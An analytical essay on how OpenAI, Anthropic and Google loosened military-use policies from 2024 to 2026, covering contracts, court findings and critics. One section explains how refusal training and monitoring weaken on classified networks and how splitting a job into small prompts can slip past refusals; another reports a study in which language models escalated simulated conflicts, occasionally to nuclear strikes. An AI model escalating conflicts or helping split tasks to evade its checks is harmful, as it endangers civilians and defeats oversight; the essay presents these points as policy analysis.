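OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) prohibited any "activity that has high risk of physical harm." OpenAI listed "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*, which broke the story. The new policy instead told users not to harm themselves or others. Its examples, reprinted in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), included "develop or use weapons, injure others or destroy property." OpenAI revised the wording again in its *Usage policies* (2025).

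| Subject | Before January 10, 2024 | After January 10, 2024 | From October 29, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military work | Banned | Not mentioned | National security and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval |
| Weapons | No development | No development or use | No development, procurement or use |
| Physical harm | No activity with a high risk of it | No harming yourself or others | No terrorism or violence |
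| Property and computer systems | No generating malware | No destroying property or breaching security | No destroying or breaching other people's property or systems |
| Government decisions | No "high risk government decision-making" | No automated decisions affecting people's rights, for example in policing or migration | No automating high-stakes decisions without human review, including in national security |

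OpenAI made its weapons rule slightly stricter in 2024, extending it to cover using weapons as well as developing them. But the old policy, read plainly, had also banned the military from using OpenAI's models for the other work that takes up much of its time, such as payroll, logistics, translation and planning. The new policy allowed any of this work that didn't involve weapons or cause harm.

The Intercept cited writing code and processing procurement orders as tasks that support killing without being violent themselves. Fox Walker, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, told the news site Verdict that the change could also allow work on budgeting tools, non-lethal technology and military strategy, Army Technology reported. The Intercept found signs that American military personnel were already using custom versions of ChatGPT for paperwork. In 2023, OpenAI would not say whether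 it would enforce its ban.

Using AI for strategy is more worrying than using it for paperwork. An AI adviser that recommends an attack doesn't fire a weapon, so it is unclear whether the new policy banned it. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) tested how models of the time behaved when they made such decisions themselves. In each simulation, eight copies of a model each ran an imaginary country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear strikes. All five models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons.

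The researchers warned that their results depended on how they had set up the game, and the models are now long out of date. Nobody had proposed letting GPT-4 command an army unsupervised. But the paper appeared the same month OpenAI dropped its ban, so there was already some evidence that its models gave dangerous military advice.

### The reasons OpenAI gave in January 2024

OpenAI first said it wanted clearer rules. Its spokesperson Niko Felix told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were "easy to remember and apply," because ordinary users could now build their own chatbots with its tools. He said the principle "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp.

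The Intercept then asked whether the ban on harm ruled out all military use, and Felix declined to say. The new policy was therefore less clear on this point than the old one, which had explicitly banned military use.

The company's other reason was that it was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on a contest to build software that finds and fixes security flaws automatically. Engadget's *OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology* quotes OpenAI as saying it "was not clear" whether the old policy allowed such work. In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said many people had thought that "what was essentially a blanket prohibition on military" ruled out beneficial projects. OpenAI had also held early talks with the government about preventing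 suicide among veterans.

These are good uses of AI, and Anthropic and Google were helping with the DARPA contest too. But DARPA had announced the contest in 2023, so OpenAI was helping a military agency while its policy banned military use. When The Washington Times (2024) asked whether the DARPA work had broken the old policy, OpenAI replied that it had changed the policy to provide clarity.

OpenAI's reasons for removing the whole ban justified only an exception for cyber defense and health care. Such an exception would have solved this problem, been just as clear, and kept the ban on all other military use.

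### What the critics objected to

Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said the new language "remains vague and raises questions about how OpenAI intends to approach enforcement." Felix's refusal to answer The Intercept's question supports her criticism. Myers West also found the timing notable, given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza.

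Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had warned about the risks of military use in a 2022 paper written with OpenAI researchers, thought the new policy put flexibility and compliance with the law ahead of safety. This is only partly fair, because OpenAI still banned developing weapons, which is often legal. Her other objection, which neither of OpenAI's reasons addressed, was that language models make too many mistakes for war and that using them there would cause more civilian casualties.

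Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied AI since the 1970s, could imagine the new wording letting OpenAI support military operations as long as its work didn't directly involve developing weapons, "narrowly defined." She thought it would be disingenuous to support such operations while denying any involvement with weapons, because a weapon depends on the command system around it.

### The Anduril partnership

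Lazzaro (2024) reported in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that OpenAI was looking for military customers by October 2024. A week later, OpenAI (2024) gave a much broader justification than it had in January. It wrote that democracies should lead in AI, and that AI could help them "protect people, deter adversaries, and even prevent future conflict." Its examples of possible work were still mild: scientific research, logistics, translation, summarizing documents, and studying how to reduce civilian harm. Two internal teams would review each proposed use.

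On December 4, OpenAI announced a partnership with Anduril, an American company that makes military drones and the software to run them. The press release, published by ASDNews as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), describes a project to protect American and allied forces from drones and other aircraft. The companies would train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats. The models would quickly combine information and reduce the workload of human operators, so that a defense system could "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time."

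The project fits awkwardly with OpenAI's policy at the time, because a drone is property and soldiers often destroy drones by shooting them down with a weapon. OpenAI could argue that its model only helps to spot the drone and that something else destroys it, but Suchman had called that separation disingenuous. A better defense is that the policy was meant to prevent harm, and stopping an armed drone before it reaches a barracks does so. That reading is sensible, but the policy had no written exception for self-defense.

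Some OpenAI employees objected on the day the companies announced the deal. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarizes their internal messages, which The Washington Post saw. The employees doubted that OpenAI could limit the technology to drone defense and asked how it would prevent use against aircraft with people on board. One accused the company of playing down what it meant to work with a weapons maker. Other employees supported the deal.

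OpenAI's leaders replied that the project was solely defensive. But the press release listed "legacy manned platforms" among the aerial threats to American and allied forces, and a system that can recognize a hostile plane can help shoot it down, so the employees had good reason to ask about crewed aircraft.

The leaders also argued that elected governments need advanced technology because authoritarian states will pursue military AI anyway. Some employees pointed out that the United States also arms authoritarian allies. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar, for example, buy American weapons. The announcement promised to protect "allied" forces but did not name the allies.

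In the national security principles it published in July 2026, OpenAI rejected "a categorical distinction between offense and defense" because the same capability can serve either purpose. The principles allow offensive operations within certain limits and do not rule out help with targeting, though they require extra scrutiny for it. When OpenAI's leaders described the Anduril deal as defensive in 2024, they were talking about a single project, so the new principles don't show that they misled anyone. But employees who accepted the deal because it was defensive had no guarantee that later work would be too.

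### OpenAI for Government

On June 16, 2025, OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Government, which brought its existing work for public agencies under one name. The program offered federal, state and local governments secure versions of OpenAI's most capable models, technical support and advance notice of new products. It also offered custom models for national security "on a limited basis."

The first new customer was the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), with a contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI described the work as improving administration, for example by helping service members and their families get health care, making purchasing data easier to study, and supporting cyber defense. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) called for prototypes to address "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and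 enterprise domains." OpenAI's description mainly covered the less controversial "enterprise" half, meaning office work.

The Pentagon's notice uses the word "warfighting" but gives no examples, so the word alone doesn't show that OpenAI's models would help anyone fight. A CDAO official told reporters that the aim was to build AI agents for mundane tasks, according to Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025). An OpenAI official added that every use must follow the company's policies, which still banned developing or using weapons.

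The civilian side of the program has grown quickly. In a 2026 agreement with the federal government's purchasing agency, OpenAI waived its usual license fee of $15 per user per month and halved its usage charges. By then more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT.

### The four Pentagon awards

A month after OpenAI's award, CDAO (2025) announced similar awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million. All four companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows," in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself, for many kinds of military work. CDAO's head, Doug Matty, said the areas that would benefit included warfighting, intelligence and business systems.

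The other three contract notices are almost identical to OpenAI's and use the same phrase about warfighting and enterprise work. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, reproduces Anthropic's, and EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025) gives Google's. The third, in EnvZone's *AIQ Phase Secures $200M Defense Agreement to Build Next-Gen AI Capabilities* (2025), names AIQ Phase, which must be xAI's contracting arm, since xAI was the only other winner the Pentagon announced. Anthropic described its task almost as broadly, as prototyping AI "capabilities that advance U.S. national security."

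The $200 million figure was a ceiling. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to each company at the start:

4 × $1,999,998 = about $8 million, or 1% of the $800 million total

The Pentagon would pay the rest only if it exercised its options under the contracts (Breaking Defense, 2025). By the end of March 2026, OpenAI's entry in HigherGov still showed only about $2 million, although the Pentagon had extended the contract by a year. Even the full $200 million would have been just 2% of the $10 billion in annual revenue that OpenAI claimed in June 2025. The companies' interest in these contracts is therefore better explained by the chance to win larger ones later, or by a sincere belief that the American military should have good AI, than by the direct income.

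Buying from four companies follows Forethought's advice that a military should not depend on a single AI developer. But Forethought also wanted contracts to limit how the military uses AI, and none of the published notices mentions such limits. Any limits would have to come from each company's usage policy or from unpublished contract terms.

### Whether OpenAI broke a promise

The military ban was a rule for OpenAI's customers. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, points out that a developer can negotiate looser terms with a particular customer while the public believes the published policy still applies. OpenAI had also told users in 2023 that its policies might change, so it broke no promise by removing the ban.

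The 2018 Charter binds OpenAI itself, and its promise not to enable harmful uses or undue concentrations of power did not change when OpenAI removed the ban. But the ban had made that promise easier to check. While it was in place, anyone who learned of a contract with an army could ask why OpenAI was allowing a forbidden use. Now they have to find out what the army does with the model and whether that harms humanity, which is much harder.

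OpenAI gave little notice that it had dropped its ban on military use. In its changelog for January 10, OpenAI wrote only that it had updated the policies "to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." The company published the new text openly, but it explained the military change only after journalists noticed it.

The reasons OpenAI gave in January cover the DARPA contest, the work with veterans, and the cyber defense and health care parts of the Pentagon contract. They don't cover the Anduril partnership or warfighting, which OpenAI didn't mention that month. The argument that democracies need strong AI does cover them, and Altman had made a version of it in his July 2024 op-ed, months before the Anduril deal. That argument may well be a good one, but OpenAI first removed the rule for a few modest projects and made the case for much larger ones afterward.

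The October 2025 policy partly restored the old restriction by requiring OpenAI's approval for any national security or intelligence use. This gives OpenAI more control over customers than the January 2024 wording did, but it does not restrain OpenAI itself, which decides what to approve and has a commercial interest in approving requests. In July 2026, OpenAI also applied its new principles to its existing Pentagon work, including the classified agreement it had signed earlier that year. The principles permit some help with targeting, while the October 2025 policy bans the use of weapons, and OpenAI has not publicly explained how it reconciles the two.

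## Anthropic's work with Palantir and US intelligence agencies

Between June 2024 and early 2026, Anthropic loosened its rules for particular government customers in several steps while keeping its public policy strict. OpenAI had instead opened its models to the military by rewriting a public policy. Anyone who read only Anthropic's public policy would therefore have misunderstood what American agencies could do with Claude.

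### How the permitted uses widened

In June 2024, Anthropic offered Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's government cloud services. Its contracts with "carefully selected government agencies" also included exceptions to its usage policy that allowed legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic's examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military action early enough for diplomats to prevent it.

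Anthropic kept its bans on censorship, disinformation, malicious hacking, and designing or using weapons. It also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, its rating for models that it thinks don't substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

In November 2024, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced that American intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software. The system was accredited at Impact Level 6, the level for Secret data. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* lists the advertised tasks, including finding patterns in large amounts of data, reviewing documents and helping officials make decisions in "time-sensitive situations." The announcement added customers, including people who plan and fight wars, without adding new permissions.

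In June 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security agencies. According to Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand defense documents and important foreign languages. Anthropic listed strategic planning and "operational support" among their uses. A person familiar with the models told Nextgov/FCW that they could run in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

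The next month, Anthropic said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, would make Claude available to more than 10,000 staff, partly for research on nuclear deterrence. Much deterrence research doesn't involve weapons design, but outsiders can't check whether Livermore's scientists use Claude for the part that does.

In October 2025, an unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic planned to add four more permissions because AI models had become more capable and reliable. Anthropic didn't respond to Axios, but court papers from 2026 confirm much of the change. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that by January 2026 the Pentagon's version of the usage policy permitted "offensive cyber operations, and certain intelligence collection."

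| Use | June 2024 exceptions | Plan reported in October 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing foreign intelligence | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Making recommendations based on it | Not covered | Allowed | Unclear |
| Collecting intelligence | Not covered | Not mentioned | Allowed in certain cases |
| Cyber operations | Malicious ones banned | Allowed with a human in the loop | Offensive ones allowed |
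| War games and military training materials | Not covered | Allowed | Simulation in use |
| Trying out possible future uses | Restricted | Allowed in test environments | Unclear |
| Weapons | Design and use banned | Not mentioned | Lethal autonomous warfare banned, other limits unclear |
| Surveillance | Banned without consent | Not mentioned | Mass surveillance of Americans banned |
| Censorship and disinformation | Banned | Not mentioned | Unclear |

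The change on hacking is the clearest reversal. In 2024 Anthropic specifically excluded malicious cyber operations from the exceptions. That arguably left room for American attacks on hostile networks, but Axios' source said that until October 2025 agencies used Claude only for tasks such as analyzing cyber threats. By March 2026, the company was using its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) to promote Claude's ability to complete software projects for offensive cyber operations "autonomously." This is compatible with the reported condition because a human could still decide whether to launch the attack, but Claude would do much of the work.

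Anthropic also told the court that its policy had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, the two limits it later refused to give up in its contract dispute with the Pentagon. That is true, because a ban on all use of weapons includes autonomous ones. But in 2024 these were two of many limits, most of which Anthropic was willing to drop to keep the Pentagon as a customer.

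Anthropic published the first exceptions on its website, but the later ones became public through an unnamed source and a lawsuit. Klyman warned about this gap between public and negotiated terms.

### How Claude runs on a classified network

Suppose a Navy analyst wants to know which of several hundred intercepted messages mention a particular ship. The request would go roughly like this:

1. The analyst types the question into Palantir's software on a classified network.
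2. The software finds the relevant messages and combines them with the question into a prompt.
3. It sends the prompt to a copy of Claude on Amazon's classified servers.
4. Claude's answer returns to Palantir's software, which shows it to the analyst or passes it to another program.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic partners with AWS and Palantir to provide AI models* (2024) reports that agencies use Claude inside Palantir's secure infrastructure through SageMaker, an Amazon service for running AI models. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, told Fortune (2026), "It's our stack that runs the LLMs" (large language models).

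Anthropic takes no part in the four steps. It hands over a finished model beforehand, and the cloud company and the Pentagon test the model before anyone uses it. The District Court found that, after that, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The model doesn't change by itself, so if Anthropic wants Claude to behave differently, it has to train a new model and persuade the Pentagon to install it.

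The ordinary commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, which work differently in Claude Gov:

| Protection | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Training that makes the model refuse some requests | Yes | Yes, but the model refuses less |
| Automatic monitoring | Can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it | Records a risk score for each prompt but can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see the scores |
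| Usage policy | Anthropic can investigate suspected abuse | Anthropic relies on the contract |

Anthropic can therefore refuse a request on a classified network only by training the model in advance to refuse it. The D.C. Circuit treated this as real control in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a parallel case. The court noted that restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion." The best-documented incident involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

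Anthropic argued that it had no back door or "kill switch." The appeals judges replied that the Pentagon will need new versions of the model and that Anthropic shapes how each one behaves, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Both points are right, since Anthropic has considerable control over the next model even though it cannot control one already in use.

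### Whether a usage policy can be enforced there

Training Claude to refuse works best for requests that are recognizably harmful in any context, such as how to make nerve gas. It works much less well for mass surveillance, because Palantir's software can split a large job into small ones. A prompt asking Claude to match two lists of names may not show whether the names belong to smugglers or protesters, which only someone who can see the whole project would know.

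The risk scores could help, but the scores alone would tell Anthropic little even if the Pentagon shared them. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 breaks the rules, and the monitor flags 90% of those along with 1% of the harmless ones. In a million prompts, there would be:

- 100 violations, of which the monitor flags 90
- 999,900 harmless prompts, of which it flags 9,999

Only 90 of the 10,089 flagged prompts, about 0.9%, would be real violations, and somebody would have to read the prompts to find them.

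Some Anthropic staff could legally do this, because the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review and some employees have personal clearances. But a military is unlikely to let a supplier read its secret questions. More realistically, a government inspector general could review a sample and report violations to Congress, and perhaps in outline to the supplier. There is no public sign that Anthropic's contracts included anything like this.

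The remaining means of enforcement is the contract. If Anthropic learned of a violation, it could complain to Palantir, end the agreement or withhold its next model. Withholding the model has some force as a threat because AI models go out of date within months. But Anthropic would probably learn of a violation only through a leak, a whistleblower or a remark from a contractor.

Usage rules work on customers who ask first. *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic turned down contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies who wanted exceptions for tasks including surveillance of US citizens. Anthropic lost business and annoyed the White House by refusing, which is good evidence that it meant the rule. The case doesn't show what would have happened if the contractors had gone ahead without asking.

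A policy can still have some effect when the supplier can't monitor compliance, because government lawyers read contracts and an official who wants to break one may need colleagues to go along with it. Forethought's argument for putting limits into defense contracts relies partly on this. But such a policy restrains the Pentagon only as far as its own staff respect it. Anthropic's assurance to Fox News that "We work closely with our partners to ensure compliance" suggests more oversight than the company had.

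### What is known about Venezuela and Iran

The Department of War began using Claude "in connection with various military operations" in 2024, according to an April 2026 appeals court order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's current uses. Neither the court nor the chief executive named a particular operation.

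American forces captured Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro on January 3, 2026. In February, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the military had used Claude through Palantir in the operation. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and Anthropic declined to say whether anyone had used Claude in any specific operation. Albergotti added that Claude had appeared on the screens of officials monitoring the raid.

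The Guardian, in an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reported that it was unclear what Claude had done and cited the Venezuelan defense ministry's figure of 83 people killed. Albergotti thinks Claude played "no meaningful role" in seizing Maduro. People at Palantir told him that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of a customized application and often serve to make it easier to use. This gives reason to doubt the more dramatic versions of the story, but a small component can still matter if, for example, it summarizes reports on where the target is sleeping.

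The Guardian also pointed out that Anthropic's public terms prohibit using Claude for violent ends, but the Pentagon had its own terms. In a March 2026 memo, the Pentagon official Emil Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned a use in military systems that its terms "clearly permitted." No one disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The memo doesn't name the operation, but press reports link the episode to the Maduro raid. If those reports are right, neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon believed that the raid had broken the rules.

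Accounts differ on what Anthropic asked. A senior defense official told Albergotti that an Anthropic official discussed the raid with a Palantir executive at a routine meeting, and that the executive took this as disapproval and reported it to the Pentagon. Anthropic called the account false and said its only talks with partners about the matter were "routine discussions on strictly technical matters." The district court found nothing in the government's record to show whether the question was about Claude's abilities, the law or morality.

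Whichever version is true, the episode shows a serious problem with enforcement. A supplier that can't see how its model is used can only ask, and here asking was enough to damage its relationship with the customer. The Pentagon later cited the episode as one of its reasons for declaring Anthropic a supply chain risk, and other suppliers have probably concluded that they shouldn't ask.

The US air campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026, a day after President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Anthropic cited a Wall Street Journal report that the first strikes used its tools. Unnamed defense officials told The Washington Times (2026) in March that the military was using Claude in the campaign. Fox News reported that the military confirmed using "advanced AI tools" and said that humans make the final decisions,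 but this does not specifically confirm the use of Claude.

The military was still using Claude in late March, mainly through Palantir's Maven Smart System, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. The system grew out of Project Maven, which Google employees protested in 2018, and commanders use it to combine intelligence and choose targets. That puts Claude close to targeting decisions, but there is no official account of which tasks it performed.

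Even heavy use in targeting might have complied with Anthropic's remaining limits, which rule out weapons that select and attack targets without a human. They would allow Claude to draft a list of targets for officers to approve. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully the officers check. If ten officers each spent ten hours a day reviewing a list of 1,000 targets, they would have six minutes for each one:

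(10 officers × 10 hours × 60 minutes) ÷ 1,000 targets = 6 minutes

Six minutes may be enough for a radar station in the desert, but not for a city building that might have families inside.

### The arguments for working with the Pentagon

The company's main public argument is that democracies need AI to defend themselves. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote of "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies." He had made the same case in "Machines of Loving Grace." When Anthropic created its first exceptions, a few months before that essay, it gave the milder reason that AI could help elected governments serve their citizens and "promote peace and security."

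Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic safety researcher, defended the partnership on the forum LessWrong in November 2024, speaking for himself. He wrote that Anthropic had been open with its staff about the deal. He argued that the US government is too important for people worried about catastrophic AI risks to shut out, and that it would get AI elsewhere anyway. Analyzing intelligence seemed clearly fine to him, but he thought other uses would need much more careful thought. He also warned that people working on catastrophic risks would lose focus if they tried to prevent every misuse by a government.

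Hubinger was defending the rules of November 2024, when Anthropic had not yet allowed offensive hacking and nobody had reported Claude's use in a raid or a bombing campaign. His argument about engaging with the government still applies to the later work, but his judgment that the work was harmless may not.

Supporters can also argue that a cautious supplier shapes norms by writing limits into its contracts, explaining to officials where its models fail, and setting an example for other suppliers. Michael's memo treated Anthropic's limits as a serious constraint, which shows that they mattered to the Pentagon. But until the dispute, Anthropic's military customers had influenced it more than it had influenced them. Between June 2024 and January 2026, Anthropic moved toward what these customers wanted, and there is no known case in which they adopted a stricter rule because of Anthropic.

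### The objections

Critics in the effective altruism movement, which has long had close ties to Anthropic, objected as soon as the company announced the Palantir deal. They argued that Anthropic couldn't guarantee harmless use through a policy, especially on Amazon's hardware, which it could not control or inspect. The court findings have since shown they were right about this. They also dismissed as lip service one of Anthropic's criteria for adapting its rules, an agency's willingness to engage in "ongoing dialogue," which an agency can do while keeping its operations secret.

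Critics also complained more broadly that Anthropic seemed to understand safety as preventing unintended harm, not harm in general. That isn't quite fair, because Anthropic also tries to stop deliberate misuse such as bioterrorism. But it accepts that democratic governments may use force, and it is willing to help them. A pacifist will reject that however well the model works. Other critics may accept it in principle but still ask whether a particular raid or war was justified. Anthropic says it leaves that question to the government, and Amodei wrote in his February statement that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations."

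The AI Now Institute's *Mind the Gap*, an October 2024 paper by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argued that the debate about dangerous AI had focused too much on whether models could help someone build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. This had drawn attention away from militaries' existing use of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, where mistakes can kill civilians.

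This criticism fits Anthropic's first exceptions well. Anthropic limited them to models it considered unlikely to assist in a catastrophe, and then allowed intelligence analysis, one of the uses AI Now worries about most. Analysis is also hard to separate from targeting. A report that a tank column is gathering near a border can give diplomats time to act, as Anthropic hoped, but a pilot can also use it to decide where to drop a bomb. Anthropic doesn't know who reads such a report on a classified network.

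*Mind the Gap* also warned that commercial models learn from personal data that nobody can reliably remove, and that using them in military systems gives enemies new ways to attack. An enemy could plant misleading text online for a future model to learn from. The paper concluded that military AI might need to be kept completely separate from commercial models.

Defenders can reply that human analysts make mistakes too, and that an overworked one who misses a warning can also get civilians killed. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, and a separate military model trained on much less data might make more errors. These points are reasonable but depend on error rates that neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon has published for this kind of work. Anthropic itself considers Claude too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. If it is, the people who check its intelligence summaries need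 enough time to find the mistakes.

### How the arrangement ended

By September 2026, the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" without any effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir has an interest in showing that its software works with any model, so Sankar may have understated the effect.

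If Sankar is right, the argument for shaping norms from inside looks weaker, because a customer that can replace a supplier in about seven months doesn't have to accept its limits for long. Anthropic had more leverage when it offered something rivals lacked. In April 2026, while the Pentagon was calling the company a supply chain risk in court, news reports cited by the District Court indicated that the National Security Agency, part of the same department, had started using Anthropic's new hacking model, Mythos.

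## Google's removal of its pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google had a dispute with its employees over military AI years before Anthropic had one with the Pentagon. In 2018, pressure from employees led Google to leave a drone project and promise in writing not to build AI for weapons or abusive surveillance. Google withdrew the promise in February 2025.

### Project Maven and the staff letter

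Under Project Maven, Google built software that labeled cars, buildings and people in military drone footage. Trope notes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that such software can also help operators pick targets for drone strikes. Diane Greene, then head of Google's cloud business, assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons.

More than 3,000 employees disputed Greene's assurance in an April 2018 letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. They wrote that it ruled out only "a narrow set of direct applications," because once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with those tasks. They asked Google to cancel the project and to publish and enforce a policy of never building "warfare technology." Dozens of employees resigned the following month, according to *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher,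 2018).

Google said it would not renew the contract but didn't cancel it, and Trope thinks it probably had no right to cancel. Federal contracts commonly require a supplier to keep working during a dispute, and a supplier that stops gets a bad record that counts against its later bids. Google published its AI Principles about a week after that announcement, as AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reported.

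The employees wanted Google out of "the business of war," but Pichai ruled out only certain applications and left Google free to do other military work. His list may not have excluded even Maven, since the software labeled objects and others would carry out any attack. Over the next three years, Google won contracts to detect corrosion on Navy ships, help maintain Air Force aircraft and supply part of a large CIA cloud system.

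### What Google deleted in 2025

On February 4, 2025, Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, announced new principles in the Google blog post *Responsible AI*. The table compares the 2018 list with the new text, *AI Principles*.

| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | None whose main purpose is to injure people | Not mentioned |
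| Surveillance | None that violates international norms | Not mentioned, though Google promises to promote privacy |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose violates them | Oversight and due diligence that aim to align with them |
| Other risks of harm | Proceed only if benefits substantially outweigh risks | Proceed where benefits substantially outweigh risks |

EFF, a digital rights group, counted four deleted points, one for each row of the table. Two survive in some form, but Google did not replace the bans on weapons and abusive surveillance. An engineer who objected to a missile project could once have pointed to the list. Now the engineer has to persuade managers, who may want the contract, that the benefits don't justify the harm.

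Google published the new text but didn't point out what it had removed. The blog post doesn't contain the words "weapon" or "surveillance." When the news agency AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred it to that post, according to Fortune (2025). Senator Markey's office criticized the post's "vague language." OpenAI had been similarly quiet about dropping its ban on military use a year earlier, though Google gave a reason the day it made the change.

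Google had warned that the list could change. In 2018, it promised "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time," and a 2024 copy of the principles ends by saying the list "may evolve." So Google withdrew a promise it had described as revisable, rather than secretly breaking one. But Pichai had also called the principles "concrete standards" that would affect business decisions, and few readers would have taken "evolve" to mean that the whole list might disappear.

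### "Democracies should lead"

Hassabis and Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that "democracies should lead in AI development." They argued that companies and governments that share democratic values should build AI that protects people and supports national security. Hassabis later told TIME (*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*) that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take for granted that democratic values would win.

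This is a good reason to work with democratic governments, but Google was already free to do that. It needed to delete the list only if it wanted to do work the list excluded. Hassabis and Manyika could have argued that democracies under attack need better weapons and that Google should help build them, but they didn't. Their reason supports deleting the surveillance pledge even less, because a country that leads by respecting human rights doesn't need surveillance that violates international norms.

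Google could also have made an exception for democracies and kept both bans for everyone else. The new principles don't mention democracies, so they don't confine military sales to the governments that Hassabis and Manyika had in mind.

Google could have given most of this reason in 2018, because China had announced the year before that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. In December 2019, as Trope recounts, Palantir cofounder Peter Thiel said that helping the American government was "always the ethical decision" for anyone choosing between America and China, but Google kept its pledge for another five years.

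By 2025, Russia had invaded Ukraine, which supports Hassabis's point about a more dangerous world. AI had also changed. Hassabis said in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025) that Google's values were the same and that the difference was large language models. In 2018, a military usually needed a supplier to build a system for each task, so Google could refuse the task. A model like Gemini, Google's main AI model, can do thousands of tasks, and several companies sell similar models.

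That makes a ban on particular uses harder to enforce, but also less of an obstacle to sales. Gemini's main purpose isn't to injure anyone, so Google could have sold it to the Pentagon for translation, logistics or programming under the 2018 list.

The blog post doesn't discuss two other possible motives, competition with other AI labs and concern about relations with the Trump administration. OpenAI and Anthropic had both begun working with the American military in 2024, and Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration two weeks before the change. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023, speculated that the company feared the administration would treat it badly if it refused to make weapons, though he said he had no inside information. Competition would explain the timing about as well.

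### Whether the principles had changed

Hassabis told TIME that "Nothing's changed about our principles," because, he said, the fundamental test had always been whether the benefits substantially outweighed the risk of harm. That test was only the first of four items in the 2018 list. The other three ruled out technologies regardless of their benefits.

Alex Turner, a former DeepMind research scientist, made the same objection in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). He wrote that Hassabis couldn't both remove the prohibitions and say that nothing had changed, and that nobody can violate a principle of "I'll decide when I see it."

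Hassabis gave a better defense to his biographer, whom Turner quotes. He said it was "not realistic to create bright-line principles years in advance," because the lines would probably be in the wrong places. He preferred to earn the trust of Google's leaders and take part in decisions when a problem came up. The lines Google drew in 2018 could well have been wrong, but the company has not named a worthwhile project that they blocked. OpenAI could at least point to a cyber defense contest when it dropped its own ban.

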